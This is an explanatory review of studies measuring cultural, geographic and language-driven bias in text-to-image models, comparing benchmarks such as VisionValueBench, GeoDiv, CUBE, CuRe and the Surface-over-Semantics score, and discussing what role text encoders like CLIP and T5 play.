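A picture can look American because of its houses and clothes, or because of how the people in it treat one another. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of default in *Whose Values Are Generated?* with a benchmark called VisionValueBench, which does not rely on CLIP scores. The benchmark uses six dimensions of values from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including power distance, or how far people accept unequal authority.

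The benchmark's prompts describe a situation without specifying which values to show. "A teacher and students communicating in a classroom", for example, could produce an image of students raising their hands while the teacher lectures, or of a teacher leaning in to listen to a student. The researchers had a language model adapt 2,953 existing questions about values into prompts, then removed 180 prompts that favoured one side, such as one about a person "indulging" in a dessert. They tested 960 of the rest, 160 for each dimension.

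For the main results, three AI models that accept images looked for visible evidence of either side in each picture. All three then checked the pooled evidence, and a value counted as present if at least two of them accepted it. For a dimension with opposite sides A and B, a system's score is

S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

where each term is a number of pictures. Pictures with no evidence for either side don't count. If 55 pictures show only individualism, 25 only collectivism and 20 both, the score is 0.30.

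Lyu and colleagues report 82.92% agreement between the automatic method and human reviewers, but always answering "no" would have scored about 70%, because 167 of the 240 human labels behind that figure were "no". Those labels recorded whether a value was present, and they came from five members of the laboratory who reviewed only 20 pictures. Against a second set of human labels, based on evidence in the pictures themselves, agreement was 80.42%. The method missed 45 of the 97 values that the reviewers saw, though it rarely reported one that they didn't see.

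The six systems were Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.0. Their scores were similar on most dimensions. The table compares them with country scores, which run from 0 to 100 and come from The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes Hofstede's figures. The systems' scores combine results from English and Chinese prompts, with and without a named country.

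| Dimension | Scores of the six systems | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.79 to −0.60 | 40 | 80 |
| Individualism | −0.02 to 0.34 | 60 | 43 |
| Achievement (as opposed to care) | −0.21 to −0.06 | 62 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.07 to 0.28 | 46 | 30 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.60 to 0.72 | 50 | 77 |
| Indulgence (as opposed to restraint) | 0.53 to 0.80 | 68 | 24 |

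The pictures lean the same way as the American scores on power distance, individualism and indulgence, but not on the other three dimensions. They lean towards care, while the United States scores towards achievement. Five of the six systems lean towards avoiding uncertainty, while the United States scores slightly below the midpoint. The pictures also lean strongly towards long-term orientation, on which the United States scores exactly in the middle and China scores high.

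By this crude count, Thailand fits as well as the United States. Its scores fall on the same side of the midpoint as most of the pictures for care (34 on achievement), uncertainty avoidance (64) and long-term orientation (67). This match reflects the method more than it reflects Thailand, because the country scores summarise surveys of people, and nothing makes 50 on that scale equivalent to 0 on the scale used for the pictures.

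"Western" is therefore a doubtful name for the profile as a whole. The profile could equally reflect stock photography, with its images of attentive managers, families planning ahead and people enjoying their weekends. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that some values are easier to show in a still picture than others. Someone refraining from fun, for example, can look like someone doing nothing. The score for uncertainty avoidance also depends on the method of judging. In a cheaper version of the test, which listed the possible evidence before examining any picture, nearly all the systems leaned the other way.

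### What happens when the prompt names a country

Adding a country to the prompt avoids much of this problem because the situations and judges stay the same. Lyu and colleagues added sentences such as "Set the scene in China". With English prompts, naming the United States changed the scores by a median of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for China. The profile without a country is therefore closer to how the systems depict the United States than to how they depict China, even if it doesn't match Hofstede's profile of the United States.

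This agrees with what Basu and colleagues found with human raters and what *Exposing Blindspots* found with CLIP. In all three, adding "United States" to the prompt made little difference. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence for an American default than any of the scores alone.

With English prompts, naming China instead of the United States raised power distance by an average of 0.31 and lowered individualism by 0.22, both in the expected direction. In one pair of pictures from Nano Banana 2, a guest chats face to face with a higher-status host when the scene is set in the United States, but bows slightly and presents something with both hands when it is set in China. Most scores stayed on the same side of zero, however, so pictures set in China still showed more equality than hierarchy.

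Changing the language had less effect. Translating the prompts from English to Chinese without naming a country changed the scores by a median of 0.07, and none of the 36 scores (six systems on six dimensions) changed sign. The results for Hindi and Thai were similar in the three commercial systems. When the Chinese prompts named the United States, the scores changed by a median of 0.06, and when they named China, by 0.09. So the default for Chinese prompts is a little less American, but still closer to the United States than to China.

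The benchmark can't isolate the effect of the text encoders. FLUX.2, which uses a Mistral encoder, has much the same profile as the other systems, but a tool rewrote its prompts before they reached the encoder. HiDream-O1 and Ideogram also ran with prompt rewriters, and the commercial systems process prompts internally. Rewriting can change the scores a great deal. Under an alternative scoring method, in which every picture was judged on all six dimensions, HiDream-O1 scored −0.36 for uncertainty avoidance without its rewriter and 0.18 with it.

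## Do newer models draw named countries and cultures more faithfully?

Newer models probably draw named dishes, buildings and clothes more correctly than older CLIP-only models, but their pictures of any one country tend to vary less. Correctness and variety are separate properties. If a model draws the same plausible bungalow 250 times for "a house in Nigeria", each picture is correct, but together they give a false idea of Nigerian housing. A model that never learned what a dish looks like may draw a different wrong dish each time.

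### How much do pictures of one country vary?

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured variety in 160,000 generated pictures. Four models each made 250 pictures for every combination of ten kinds of object and 16 countries, using prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". Stable Diffusion 2.1 has only a CLIP text encoder, and the other three models also use T5-XXL.

The measurement had four steps:

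1. Five language models suggested questions about each kind of object, such as whether a house has a flat or a sloped roof, and another model merged their lists.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, answered each question for every picture in which the feature was visible.
3. Gemini also answered a fixed set of questions about the background, such as what kind of road it shows.
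4. Finally, Gemini rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence (impoverished to luxurious) and for maintenance (severely damaged to excellent).

Each question or rating yields a list of shares, such as 88% sloped roofs and 12% flat ones. The diversity score for a question with n possible answers is

D = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1), where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of pictures with answer i. The term exp(H) is the effective number of answers. It equals 1 if all the pictures are alike and n if they divide evenly, so D runs from 0 to 1. The 88–12 split gives 0.44, which is also the average score for the appearance of objects across the four models. Photographs from GeoDE, a collection of real pictures that people in many countries contributed, scored 0.60, the equivalent of about 82–18.

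| Model | Text encoder | Variety of objects | Variety of backgrounds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP, T5-XXL | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The overall score also includes how much the affluence and maintenance ratings vary. FLUX.1 comes last because it draws almost everything in perfect condition, so it scores only 0.15 for variety of maintenance.

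The CLIP-only model is the most varied in every column, but T5 is not clearly the cause. The score for objects falls from 0.45 in Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.40 in 3.5, although both have the same encoders. That is almost as large as the fall from 0.51 to 0.45 when T5 was added. Something other than the encoders clearly reduces variety, and it could account for the whole decline.

When variety is low, it is often because the country's name brings out one fixed feature. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses are stone and 88% of British ones are brick. Its British and American stoves always have several burners, while its Indian, Nigerian and Egyptian stoves have only one. FLUX.1 mostly draws brown bags, except for China, where they tend to be red.

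Poorer countries do not fare worse on this measure. India had the least varied pictures (0.34), followed by Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Egypt had the most varied (0.41). These differences are small, and FLUX.1's scores depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers replaced "in" with "located in" for four countries and three objects, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the old ones for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 0.45 for FLUX.1.

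Earlier work also found that variety had declined. DIG In, a 2023 study of geographic disparities by Hall and colleagues, reported that better image quality had come with a loss of geographic representation. In 2024, Astolfi and colleagues compared consistency, diversity and realism, and linked greater realism to less variety. Rassin and colleagues also found a decline in variety with prompts that name no country.

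### From poverty to polish

Across the four models, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 out of 5 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance, while pictures of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53 and 4.30. The background showed a dirt or gravel road in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and a paved road in 85% of the pictures of cars in the United States.

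These ratings come from Gemini, which could itself associate some countries with poverty. Basu, Singh and colleagues compared its ratings with those of people from 14 of the 16 countries and found correlations of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. But they couldn't recruit raters from Nigeria, one of the three countries that looked poorest in the images.

FLUX.1 mostly lacks this bias, because it makes every country look rich. Its pictures averaged 3.82 for affluence and 4.73 for maintenance, against 2.41 and 3.23 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The ratings for houses in Nigeria show the change most clearly:

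| Model | Affluence | Maintenance | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 | A run-down rural house |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2.18 | 3.81 | A well-kept house on bare earth |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 | A large suburban house with a lawn |

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use T5-XXL, but they differ much more on affluence than Stable Diffusion 3 and the CLIP-only model do. The encoder therefore can't explain most of the difference.

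FLUX.1 draws nearly the same house for Nigeria, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, with several storeys, a porch and a lawn, in a style the researchers compare to a wealthy Western suburb. A user who asks for a house in Lagos no longer gets a ruined house, but the image may resemble the American-looking default that *Exposing Blindspots* found in a related model, FLUX.1 schnell, when the prompt named no country.

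A picture that looks less local isn't always less faithful, though. Gemini also rated pictures from 1 (globalised) to 5 (deeply rooted in the local culture) for six countries. Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 3.28, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 2.79 and FLUX.1 2.66, but the real photographs in GeoDE averaged 1.87. Many real chairs and bags in Japan or Mexico look like those anywhere else. The older model may have exaggerated local character, and the newer ones may be more realistic in this respect. The evidence is weak, because Gemini's ratings correlated only 0.41 on average with people's, and the six countries were those where they agreed best.

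The researchers also tested whether the models could draw a wider range of Indian scenes on request. They added different levels of affluence to the prompts, generated more pictures for the levels that the models had neglected, and asked people from India to rate the results. Variety of affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1. So the models could already draw both rich and poor Indian settings, with or without T5, but "in India" alone produced only part of that range.

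### Do local people recognise the dish?

A picture of a particular temple can be wrong in a way that a picture of a house hardly can. Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of correctness in *Beyond Aesthetics* with CUBE, a benchmark of 1,000 dishes, landmarks, and kinds of clothing and art from eight countries. They took candidates from Wikidata, a public database, and picked those with many local Google search results. People from each country then removed unsuitable ones. Every prompt names both the item and its country, as in "A high resolution image of [food] from Japanese cuisine".

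Three people from the country in question judged each picture. They first said whether it showed something one might see in their country. If so, they rated its faithfulness, or how well it matched the named item, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly). They also rated how realistic it looked.

The study compared Google's Imagen 2 with SDXL, which uses two CLIP text encoders. The first Imagen used T5-XXL, so this is probably a comparison between CLIP and T5, but Kannen and colleagues do not name Imagen 2's encoder. The faithfulness figures below are averages of their scores for food, landmarks and art.

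| Country | Faithfulness, SDXL | Faithfulness, Imagen 2 | Looks local, SDXL | Looks local, Imagen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.6 | 3.5 | 99% | 95% |
| France | 3.3 | 3.6 | 96% | 95% |
| India | 2.7 | 3.3 | 95% | 98% |
| Italy | 2.5 | 3.1 | 82% | 87% |
| Turkey | 2.3 | 2.8 | 66% | 68% |
| Brazil | 2.1 | 2.4 | 53% | 94% |
| Nigeria | 2.0 | 2.4 | 86% | 74% |
| Japan | 1.9 | 2.5 | 84% | 91% |

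Imagen 2 was more faithful for every country except the United States. It scored higher in 20 of the 24 combinations of country and category, tied in two, and scored lower for American food and American art. As a result, the gap between the United States and the average of the other seven countries shrank from about 1.2 points to 0.6.

This is the best evidence so far for the encoder hypothesis, because the only country without a gain was the one whose items CLIP probably represented best. But Google could have produced the same pattern by training Imagen 2 on more pictures from outside the United States. Most of the researchers worked for Google, although the raters did the scoring.

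The scores are also noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters' agreement on faithfulness was 0.58 in India but only 0.09 in France. Raters in one country may also be stricter than those in another, which makes the low Japanese scores hard to interpret. Comparing the two models within a country avoids that problem. Nigeria is the clearest exception to the improvement because fewer of Imagen 2's pictures looked Nigerian, although those that did were more faithful.

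On average, Imagen 2's pictures of landmarks matched the named place better than SDXL's (3.1 against 2.7), though they looked less realistic (2.7 against 2.9). Even with these well-known items, most of Imagen 2's country averages were below or close to 3, the rating for a picture with noticeable differences from the real thing.

Imagen 2 also wasn't consistently more varied than SDXL. Kannen and colleagues ran prompts that named no country, such as "Image of tourist landmarks", in batches of eight, and used GPT-4 Turbo to help identify what each picture showed. They then calculated an effective number of countries per batch, much like GeoDiv's effective number of answers. Imagen 2 scored higher than SDXL for food (4.7 against 4.2) and art (3.4 against 2.3), but lower for landmarks (4.0 against 5.2). A human check found that only about 70% of the identifications were right.

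The correlation between Imagen 2's faithfulness and its variety within each country was close to zero on average (0.016). By category, it ranged from −0.25 for art to 0.44 for landmarks, but eight countries are too few to establish either relationship.

### Well-known and little-known items

CUBE tests popular items, so it can't show whether models have improved as much on obscure ones. For *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) assembled 300 items from 64 countries, divided equally among food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. They recruited three raters from each country who identified with its culture. The raters scored pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev on how likely the thing shown was to be found in their country and how closely the picture resembled real photographs.

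Ratings vary widely across the printed examples from the two newer models. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and each prompt gave only the item's name.

| Item | Model | Could be found in the country | Resembles real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sombrero | FLUX.1-dev | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Toquilla, a straw hat from Ecuador | FLUX.1-dev | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Spaghetti and meatballs | FLUX.1-dev | 0.93 | 0.66 |
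| Saimin, a noodle soup from Hawaii | FLUX.1-dev | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Omurice, a Japanese omelette with rice | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Chicken biryani | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Rege and colleagues chose these pairs for their contrast, so they are illustrations rather than averages. Saimin scored badly even though it is American, which suggests that obscurity matters as well as nationality. But obscurity isn't the whole explanation either, because biryani is famous and scored worse.

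Prompts for banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, show how the text and image sides can both fail. A model drew a bank when given only the word "banku", and a man when the prompt added Ghana. It drew food only when the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling. The researchers report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Ideogram 2.0 all fail to draw banku faithfully from its name and country alone.

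The bank in the picture suggests that the text encoder confused "banku" with a more common word that looks similar. If so, a better encoder could help by placing "banku" near "dumpling". But a Ghanaian rater said that even the picture generated from the full description showed a generic dumpling that didn't reflect Ghanaian cooking. Here the model has the right category but probably lacks training pictures of the dish, as the image hypothesis predicts.

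The researchers found a similar failure in DALL-E 3, which uses T5-XXL. It reliably drew ceramic diyas (small Indian oil lamps), but when prompted for a coffee pot with "jebena, from Ethiopia", it produced pictures that didn't resemble pottery at all. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) likewise argues that adding a country's name to the prompt isn't enough, particularly for concepts from underrepresented countries.

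To study this across the whole set, Rege and colleagues measured how much an item's picture changed when the prompt also gave its category and country. They compared each picture with the model's generic picture of the category, and calculated

Δ = 0.5 + sim(name, category and country) − sim(name only)

where "sim" is the similarity to the generic picture. For banku, Δ is large if the extra words turn a bank into a dumpling. For pierogi, a Polish dumpling that the model already knows, it is small. They then correlated Δ with the raters' scores for resemblance to real photographs, using three different image encoders to measure similarity.

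| Model | Text encoder | Correlation between Δ and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | −0.38 to −0.33 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP, T5-XXL | −0.32 to −0.30 |

In the newer models, the items whose pictures changed most with a fuller description tended to be the ones people rated worst. This suggests that these models can often draw the right kind of object from a description when they don't know the item by name. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed no such pattern. The researchers point to its lower resolution and much smaller training set, but T5 might be the reason for the difference, since it handles long descriptions better. The correlations don't show which model drew the items more accurately.

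The same study found that high variety can be a sign that a model has not learned what an item looks like. It measured how much the images of an item differed from one another as the prompt went from the bare name to a full description. The score was 0.57 for spaghetti and meatballs and 0.79 for saimin, and across the dataset people tended to give lower ratings to items with more varied images. The higher variety in older models may therefore come partly from this lack of learning. This seems to explain some of Stable Diffusion 2.1's variety in GeoDiv, where its highly varied images of cars in Indonesia include many old and dilapidated ones. Those images scored 0.85 for variety, while real photographs of Indonesian cars scored 0.49.

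*CuRe* gives another reason to distrust automatic scores for correctness, besides CLIP's poor record on culture. Many scoring models learned from the same web pictures as the image generators, so they tend to overrate the generators' pictures. No score that compares a picture with a text had a correlation above 0.28 with people's answers about whether such a thing could be found in their country.

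CultDiff (Bayramli and colleagues, 2025) has 150 items from ten countries and human ratings of three systems. *CulturalFrames* (2025) assesses whether pictures meet cultural expectations, which matters for weddings and rites because a scene can be wrong even when every object in it is right.

### What changed besides the encoder

None of these comparisons isolates the text encoder. Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, the developers also replaced the image generator's architecture and changed the training captions, making half of them machine-written. Longer captions could improve correctness by pairing more names with pictures. They could also reduce variety, because a short prompt such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria" resembles fewer of the training captions.

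Basu, Singh and colleagues also ran each model with its own recommended settings, including guidance strength. A model with stronger guidance could score lower on variety than another with the same encoder and training pictures.

Developers may also tune newer models towards images people like. Kannen and colleagues question whether optimising for attractiveness, faithfulness and realism will ever improve variety. If raters prefer tidy houses with green lawns, tuning could produce the suburbs that FLUX.1 draws without any change to the text encoder.

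## What happens when the prompt is not in English?

The language of a prompt is some evidence of where the user lives. If someone types the Hindi for "a house", an Indian house is a reasonable guess, and arguably a better one than the American house that the English words tend to produce. But a woman in a saree is the wrong image for the Hindi for "a German person".

Bayes' rule shows how one model could satisfy both requests:

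P(k | words, language) ∝ P(words | k, language) × P(k | language)

Here k is the place shown in the picture. The first guess at k comes from the prompt's language, such as India for Hindi. People write about houses everywhere, so "a house" barely changes that guess. "A German person" fits Germany far better than anywhere else, so it outweighs the first guess.

An encoder can upset this balance in two ways. It can preserve the script but lose the meaning of the words, so the image model relies only on the language and produces Indian pictures for every Hindi prompt. It can also give Hindi and English prompts identical vectors, in which case the image model can't tell the languages apart and goes back to its American default.

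For many languages, it isn't obvious which country to depict. Spanish could point to Spain, Mexico or Argentina, and Arabic to any of about twenty countries. Holtermann and colleagues add that how closely an image should follow the prompt's language depends on the subject. They suggest that "house of the president" could reasonably follow the language, but a medieval knight should look the same in any language.

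### Scoring language against meaning

Holtermann and colleagues studied the easier case, in which the prompt names a culture and the right answer is clear. They combined 171 cultural identities with three nouns ("person", "woman" and "man") and three phrasings, such as "A photo of a German person", to make 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers translated these into 13 other languages. Seven models each generated one image per prompt in every language, about 150,000 images in all.

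Their Surface-over-Semantics (SoS) score measures whether a picture looks more like the culture in the prompt or more like the usual output for the prompt's language. An image encoder, a version of CLIP, turns every picture into a vector. For each culture c, the researchers average the vectors of all pictures of that culture, whatever the prompt's language. For each language l, they average the vectors of all pictures from prompts in that language, whatever the culture. Both averages pool all seven models. The score for a picture with vector e is

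SoS = cos(semantic reference for c, e) − cos(surface reference for l, e)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score means the picture is closer to the named culture, and a negative one means it is closer to the average for the language.

For example, two models might receive the Hindi prompt for "a German person" (the numbers here are invented). One draws a man in a Bavarian hat. Its image has a similarity of 0.70 to the German average and 0.62 to the Hindi average, so it scores 0.08. The other draws a woman in a saree, and its image has similarities of 0.58 and 0.73, so it scores −0.15. The first image may still be a stereotype of Germany, because the score doesn't measure accuracy.

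To check the SoS score, three people with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds labelled 450 pictures. They chose from five cultures, including the one in the prompt and one that matched the prompt's language. SoS agreed with the majority in 74.0% of cases, against 78.2% for a method based on CLIPScore. It did better at finding surface tendencies, with 94.8% of its surface labels correct against 86.8% for CLIPScore. SoS was unreliable for English prompts, where it got only 51% right. The results also held with DINO, an image encoder trained without text, so they don't depend on CLIP's mostly English captions.

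### AltDiffusion is the exception

| Model | Text encoder | Mean SoS score |
|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | AltCLIP, built on XLM-R | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2 | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | M-CLIP, built on XLM-R | −0.043 |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | −0.048 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP | Between −0.048 and −0.007 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | Between −0.048 and −0.007 |
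| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP, T5-XXL | Between −0.048 and −0.007 |

The last three rows give ranges because Holtermann and colleagues plot those means without printing the values. They state that SDXL has the lowest mean and Kandinsky 3 the smallest negative one.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use T5-XXL, and both still lean towards the language of the prompt. This is unsurprising, because T5's tokeniser turns most non-Latin text into unknown markers. When the researchers plotted Stable Diffusion 3's pictures by similarity, those from English, German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts overlapped. Arabic, Amharic, Hindi and Turkish prompts each produced a separate cluster, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts shared one. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the only cause.

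AltDiffusion's positive score comes partly from its multilingual encoder, but Kandinsky 2.1 also has an encoder built on XLM-R and scored almost as badly as SDXL. The difference may come from the generator. *AltDiffusion* reports that the model's developers first trained the generator's key and value matrices, which connect text vectors to the picture, on the multilingual image collection LAION-5B. They then trained the whole generator on a second collection, chosen for attractive pictures. AltDiffusion's generator was therefore trained on pictures paired with vectors for captions in many languages. The two models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a multilingual encoder isn't enough on its own.

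AltDiffusion's weaknesses fit this explanation. Its pictures depended more on the prompt's language when that language was Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which its developers had not trained it on. Its average was positive, but automatic descriptions of its pictures for Hindi prompts included "saree" more than 16% of the time and "Indian" more than 19%, although the prompts covered 171 cultures.

Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion has a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages, and some in as many as six. They call a tendency strong if its median score is in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about 25 of the 98 combinations must qualify however well the models do. The finding shows which models and languages do worst, but not how bad the problem is.

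Prompts about houses produced much the same pattern as prompts about people. The researchers repeated the test in seven languages with prompts such as "A photo of a house a German person lives in", and the scores correlated with those for people at 0.876. These prompts name a culture, so the result doesn't show what a model should draw when the prompt is only "a house".

### Where in the encoder the tendency appears

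A text encoder processes a prompt in layers, and the generator normally receives the vectors from one of the last. Holtermann and colleagues gave the generator the vectors from every fourth layer and scored the resulting pictures. They did this for the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and for Flan-UL2, the T5 relative in Kandinsky 3.

In both models the scores started slightly below zero, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and became more negative in later layers. From layer 20 onwards, Kandinsky 3's scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages kept falling. The researchers suggest that an encoder with too little exposure to a language relies on surface cues, which later layers amplify. If so, more multilingual pretraining should help. But pictures from early layers often look like random noise, so the scores may have changed partly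 because the pictures became recognisable.

Kandinsky 3's pictures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that its text encoder, Flan-UL2, cannot read some scripts. More than 30% of the descriptions of its pictures for Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic prompts used words such as "butterflies", "fantastical" and "dreamlike". All six languages use scripts missing from T5's vocabulary, and Flan-UL2 probably has the same gap. If so, the encoder receives little more than markers for unknown text, and the generator produces this imagery with almost no information about the prompt.

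This would also explain why Kandinsky 3's scores differ between the two comparisons. The comparison between models uses a Hindi reference that pools pictures from all seven models, so a dreamlike picture resembles neither that reference nor the one for Germany, and scores near zero. The comparison between layers uses references from Kandinsky 3 alone, and the score falls because the dreamlike pictures closely resemble one another. Holtermann and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, Kandinsky 3's −0.007 reflects prompts whose content never reached the pictures more than it reflects a balance between language and meaning.

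### What the pictures show

To see what the surface tendency looks like, the researchers had another AI model, Qwen2-VL, describe the pictures, then looked for words that were unusually common for one combination of model and language. For Finnish prompts, more than 68% of Stable Diffusion's pictures contained trees, and many showed snowy forests. For Amharic prompts, words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush" appeared in more than 20% of the descriptions of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. For Chinese prompts, the word "blood" appeared in nearly a quarter of the descriptions of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures.

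They also compared these words with SeeGULL, a list of stereotypes about different nationalities. FLUX.1's pictures for Chinese prompts matched 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for China, or 13 of the 21 words that the paper prints. The list includes tea and rice, but also "bright", "clear", "short" and "blonde", so a match can be innocent. The Finnish list is too narrow. Its only visual stereotype is the sauna, which no model matched, and the snowy forests in the pictures did not count. The 61.9% is good evidence that Chinese text changes FLUX.1's pictures in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence about how offensive they are.

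### How can Chinese text steer FLUX.1?

FLUX.1 produces Chinese-looking pictures from Chinese prompts, which is odd because T5 supplies most of its text information and reduces a Chinese prompt to a marker for unknown text, whatever nationality the prompt names. CLIP is therefore the likeliest source of the Chinese look. Holtermann and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is an inference from how the two encoders work.

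According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), T5 provides a sequence of up to 512 vectors, one for each piece of the prompt, while CLIP provides one vector for the whole prompt. That one vector can carry a lot of information. In CLIP, each piece of text is affected only by the pieces before it, so only the marker at the end of the prompt can reflect the full text. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tested SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, by generating images from one vector at a time. For 55% of the words and phrases tested, no single vector produced a recognisable image, compared with 11% for FLUX's T5. The end marker in SDXL-Turbo had an unusually dominant role.

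CLIP's training data probably included some Chinese captions, and many of those would have come with pictures of Chinese people, food and streets. CLIP could therefore place almost any Chinese sentence near Chinese-looking pictures without learning that 德国 means Germany. T5 would supply the missing detail for an English prompt, but FLUX.1 gets little from a Chinese prompt beyond CLIP's general association with Chinese-looking pictures, so it would probably draw someone Chinese whatever nationality the prompt names.

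Holtermann and colleagues found a similar pattern. FLUX.1's scores were strongly negative for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and varied little with the nationality in the prompt, while AltDiffusion's varied much more. Another clue is that Kandinsky 3, the only one of the seven models without the Indian associations for Hindi prompts, has no CLIP text encoder.

The unknown markers could also contribute. Captions that contain them may often have come with pictures from Asia or the Middle East, and the generator could have learned that connection. But T5 uses the same marker for Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, so the marker alone can't explain why Chinese prompts produce Chinese pictures and Hindi prompts produce Indian ones.

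FLUX.1 also has a strong surface tendency in Finnish, even though T5's vocabulary covers most or all of the Finnish alphabet. T5 may split Finnish words into fragments it has rarely seen, in which case both encoders could convey that the text is Finnish without conveying what it means.

A direct test would be to give the Chinese prompt to CLIP and an empty prompt to T5, then do the reverse. If CLIP is responsible for the Chinese people in the images, only the first version should produce them. *CTA-Flux* adds a trained Chinese branch to FLUX, so its better results don't show how the original model responds to Chinese.

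### Does a multilingual encoder remove cultural content?

Ventura and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about AltDiffusion. They tested six models with 200 concepts, such as food, God and wedding, in ten languages. Some prompts translated the concept without naming a country, as in "a photo of еда" (Russian for "food"). Others named the nationality in English, as in "a photo of Russian food".

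Each picture's vector was compared with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo with Spanish style", and the closest phrase was used to identify the picture's culture. Accuracy is the share of the ten languages for which the closest nationality was the expected one.

| Model | Text encoder | Translated prompt | English prompt naming the nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 1.0 | 1.0 |
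| AltDiffusion | AltCLIP, built on XLM-R | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ventura and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion 2.1 encodes culture better than AltDiffusion. They argue that AltDiffusion's encoder removes some of the differences between cultures because it learned to give words in different languages similar vectors.

For translated prompts, this agrees with Holtermann and colleagues, who scored the same behaviour differently. Ventura and colleagues count it as a success when Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets a Russian word and draws something Russian, because the prompt named no other country. Holtermann and colleagues count it as a failure when the model gets a Russian prompt for a German person and draws a Russian. A model that mostly follows the prompt's language will therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

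The figures call for some caution. The two AltDiffusion numbers may be swapped, because Ventura and colleagues write that naming the nationality makes up for the encoder, yet they print the lower accuracy for those prompts. The study used OpenCLIP to judge the pictures, which could favour Stable Diffusion 2.1 because that model uses OpenCLIP as its text encoder. People agreed with the automatic judgement 75% of the time. The study also wrongly counts DeepFloyd IF's T5 as multilingual, so AltDiffusion is its only clear example of an encoder trained to align languages.

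An older test of multilingual models would penalize both kinds of local picture. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) introduced CoCo-CroLa, a benchmark that checks whether a model can draw ordinary things, such as dogs and airplanes, as well in other languages as in the one it learned from. *Lost in Translation?* (2024) explains that the score compares nine pictures for a word in one language with nine for the same word in the other, averaging the CLIP similarity of every cross-language pair. An Indian house for the Hindi word "house" would lose points because it doesn't look like the English version. Saxon and Wang acknowledge that cultural variation limits how high a model can score. Their test is useful for finding words that a model can't draw at all, but a model could get a nearly perfect score by drawing the American default in every language.

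### Letters without meaning

Ventura and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a script alone can change a picture. When they added a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to the English prompt "a photo of a king", the king took on features of the corresponding culture.

They then used an algorithm to search for meaningless strings in each alphabet that would make Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures look as local as possible. In tests on six concepts, the strings produced pictures judged to match the intended culture 100% of the time for Chinese and Hindi, 83% for Arabic, 67% for Hebrew and 50% for Russian. This was as good as naming the nationality in English. The strings succeeded partly because the algorithm aimed for the same kind of phrase that the researchers later used to judge the pictures. The single letters avoid this problem, but they are only examples, and their effect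 was not measured.

If nonsense in Hindi letters makes a picture look Indian, an Indian-looking picture from a real Hindi prompt does not prove that the model processed the words. Ventura and colleagues found that the more non-English text a prompt contained, the less reliably the picture showed the requested concept. So with the older encoders, a picture could look more local as the model processed less of the prompt's meaning.

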